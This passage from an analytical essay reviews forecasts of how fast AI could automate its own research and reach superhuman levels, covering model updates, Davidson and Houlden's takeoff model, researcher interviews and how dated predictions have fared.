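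The forecasters then adjust the results by judgement. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead wanted to account for AI speeding up chip design and production, which the model leaves out. He gave each simulated takeoff, from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts, an equal chance of being limited to two years, five years, ten years or not at all. About a quarter of his simulated takeoffs therefore had to finish within two years, whatever the model's other inputs were. To account for unknown delays, he also gave each takeoff a 25% chance of having to last at least six months.

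#### The November update

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed these forecasts within days. As described above, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even under Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

The forecasters responded partly by running many simulations with different inputs and keeping only those in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In the median remaining simulation, a superhuman AI researcher arrives in February 2027. The forecast moved later when they also required a factor of 1.2 in May, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 over those months is slower than in most of the simulations that passed the first filter.

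Simpler extrapolations give later dates. If research taste keeps improving at its recent pace, AI reaches the milestone in July or September 2027. The projected date is late 2027 based on Anthropic's figures for AI's share of its research, and mid-2028 based on employees' own estimates of their productivity. None of these methods accounts for further acceleration from automation, although employees may exaggerate their gains.

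Filtering is a reasonable way to update a model if its structure is right and only its inputs are uncertain. But the model gave this result so little chance that the result is also evidence that the structure is wrong, in which case the remaining simulations could be wrong too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause and reached no strong conclusion. They also published quickly and warned of possible errors. Their methods agree, but this is weaker support than it seems because most of them rely on data from Anthropic. An error in METR's estimate, or something unusual about Anthropic, would affect several methods at once.

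### Davidson and Houlden's three numbers

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden built a much simpler model in 2025, with four lines of code at its core. It starts when AI can fully automate AI research and has three main inputs: how much the new AI workforce speeds up progress at first, the returns to research effort (r), and how far software can improve.

To see how these inputs work together, suppose software efficiency had been rising tenfold a year, and automation at first makes progress five times as fast. The table shows how many years' worth of progress, at the old pace, AI would make in the next two years. For simplicity, r stays constant until software reaches its limit, and λ is 1, as in the earlier timetable.

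| r | Limit is 4 years of progress away | Limit is 10 years of progress away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 1 | 4 years, all within 10 months | 10 years |
| 1.4 | 4 years, all within 4 months | 10 years, all within 5 months |

If r is 0.7, progress slows too much for software to get near either limit in that time. If r is 1 or more, how much AI improves depends on how far software is from the limit. In practice, r would probably fall as software approached its limit, so the final improvements would take longer.

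That distance is also the input with the least evidence behind it. Davidson and Houlden estimated that learning algorithms could become 10,000 to 10 billion times as efficient as the human brain's, which is four to ten years of progress at a tenfold gain per year. They asked people with relevant expertise how much various improvements might add, and had others review the guesses. For example, their estimate of the gain from better data was "at least 3x and plausibly 300x".

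One critic asked why the gain from data couldn't be 3,000-fold or three million-fold, since the known laws of physics hardly restrict it. The critic also pointed out that half the inputs for the initial speed-up were guesses by five employees of AI companies, and worried that readers would take a long paper with equations and simulations as evidence that somebody had measured these quantities.

Davidson agreed that the range for the limits should be wider, with more probability on very dramatic explosions, and he added warnings to the paper. But he argued that the uncertainty comes from the world, not the model, and that the model at least lets people see what their own guesses imply. He also said there was some evidence, since ten orders of magnitude is a large gain compared with the history of most technologies, and r may already be below 1, in which case an explosion would end early.

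The criticism is right about how large a takeoff might be, but it matters less for whether one could happen within two years. In the example, with r at 1 or above, even the nearer limit allows four years' worth of progress in ten months. Nobody knows whether that much progress would make human-level AI far superhuman.

### What researchers said in interviews

Forecasters who specialise in takeoff may be more likely than others to expect it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed a wider range of people for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. They invited 182 researchers and 25 agreed, including 11 current or former employees of leading AI companies and 9 academics. They found seven of the 25 through published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts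 and recommendations.

Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. But 16 had doubts about explosive growth because of technical constraints, most often a shortage of computing power. People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

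Company researchers explained the disagreement by saying they had seen earlier objections fail while working inside the companies, and academics said companies have an incentive to exaggerate for investors. Both explanations are plausible, so the disagreement doesn't show which group is better informed.

We can't infer from these numbers how many AI researchers expect a takeoff within two years. The sample wasn't random, six out of seven people didn't take part, and the definition of an intelligence explosion in the interviews had no time limit. The interviews also took place before Anthropic's acceleration began.

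### How the dated forecasts have done

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that everything the *AI 2027* scenario had predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. These were the scenario's first predictions and its easiest, since it had come out only that April.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the AI 2027 scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened and found that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026. At 65%, the scenario's one-year takeoff would last about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029, which is still under two years. This assumes that the pace before a takeoff predicts the pace during one.

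The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. The forecasters themselves estimated that AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what they had predicted. One of them replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. The November update then put the research speed-up, the measure that matters most for a takeoff, five months ahead of the scenario. That lead depends on METR's estimate, whose range is wide enough that the lead could be an error.

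Kokotajlo and Lifland also kept changing their forecasts. The table shows their median dates for the Automated Coder, from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) and the August update.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The dates forecast in early 2026 were later than the scenario's March 2027. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported in January that the group had moved its forecast for superintelligence to 2034, and that Kokotajlo thought progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. By November, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, had moved from about 2030 to 2027. Such large moves in both directions show that the evidence left the dates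 very uncertain, though it is sensible to change a forecast when evidence arrives.

Other forecasters also underestimated recent progress. Greenblatt forecast too small a speed-up for 2026 and expected AI to handle easily checked software tasks only about four times the length METR measured. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the actual figure at about 20 times. But on randomly chosen work inside AI companies, agents manage tasks only a half or a third of the length METR measured.

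This difference makes some forecasts hard to grade. Clark cites Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought it reasonable to expect AI to do tasks of about 100 hours by the end of 2026. Her forecast may well be true of easily checked software but is probably false of ordinary research work.

The AI companies have set dates as well. OpenAI aimed to have an automated research "intern" by September 2026. In October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, which might be good enough for an intern, but not for one working alone. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said it might completely fail to meet that goal, but OpenAI now describes its progress as strong, according to The Indian Express.

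Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI", its term for AI with Nobel-level ability, would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research considered this unlikely. The prediction now looks hard to meet, because only a few months remain and METR found in October that AI's fully autonomous contributions to research were still small.

The forecasts that have come due were about how quickly AI would approach a takeoff, not how long one would last. Forecasters who were right about the approach could still be wrong about the takeoff itself.

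### What would have to be true

If the two years began in October 2025, when Anthropic's progress sped up, they end in October 2027. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's original forecast, the median date for superintelligence was nine months after the median date for a superhuman AI researcher. At that pace, a superhuman AI researcher would have to arrive by January 2027. Even the filtered model's median, February 2027, is a month too late.

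If the two years begin now, they end in December 2028, and a superhuman AI researcher would have to exist by about March 2028. That date is consistent with the November forecasts and OpenAI's goal, but Clark's 60% estimate covers another nine months, so his probability for March must be lower.

Whether takeoff happens within two years also depends on whether people choose to slow AI development. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately does so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. If the leading companies or governments acted on that call, takeoff could take longer than two years even if a faster one were technically possible.

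If the two years start at full automation, they exclude the wait for a superhuman AI researcher but must still cover all the progress above the human level. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide that progress into two steps, and their median estimates for the steps add up to 114 years of human research. To fit that into two years, research would have to go 57 times as fast on average. But at the low ends of their intervals, the two steps add up to only 4.7 years, and an average speed-up of 2.4 times would be enough.

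Chan and colleagues avoid guessing that distance by estimating how soon research reaches ten times today's pace, which they put at about a year and a half. Their estimate depends on r staying around 1.4 and on extra AI researchers being useful without a matching increase in experiments.

If the two years are counted from the arrival of AGI, a fast takeoff in that time is easier in one respect, because automated AI research could already be moving very fast by then. But AI's broader skills, including those that no automatic test can score, would have to keep up with its skill at improving algorithms. The time needed also depends on what counts as a fast takeoff. AI could surpass the top geniuses in most fields using data centres alone, but producing a century of technology in a year would also take laboratories and factories.
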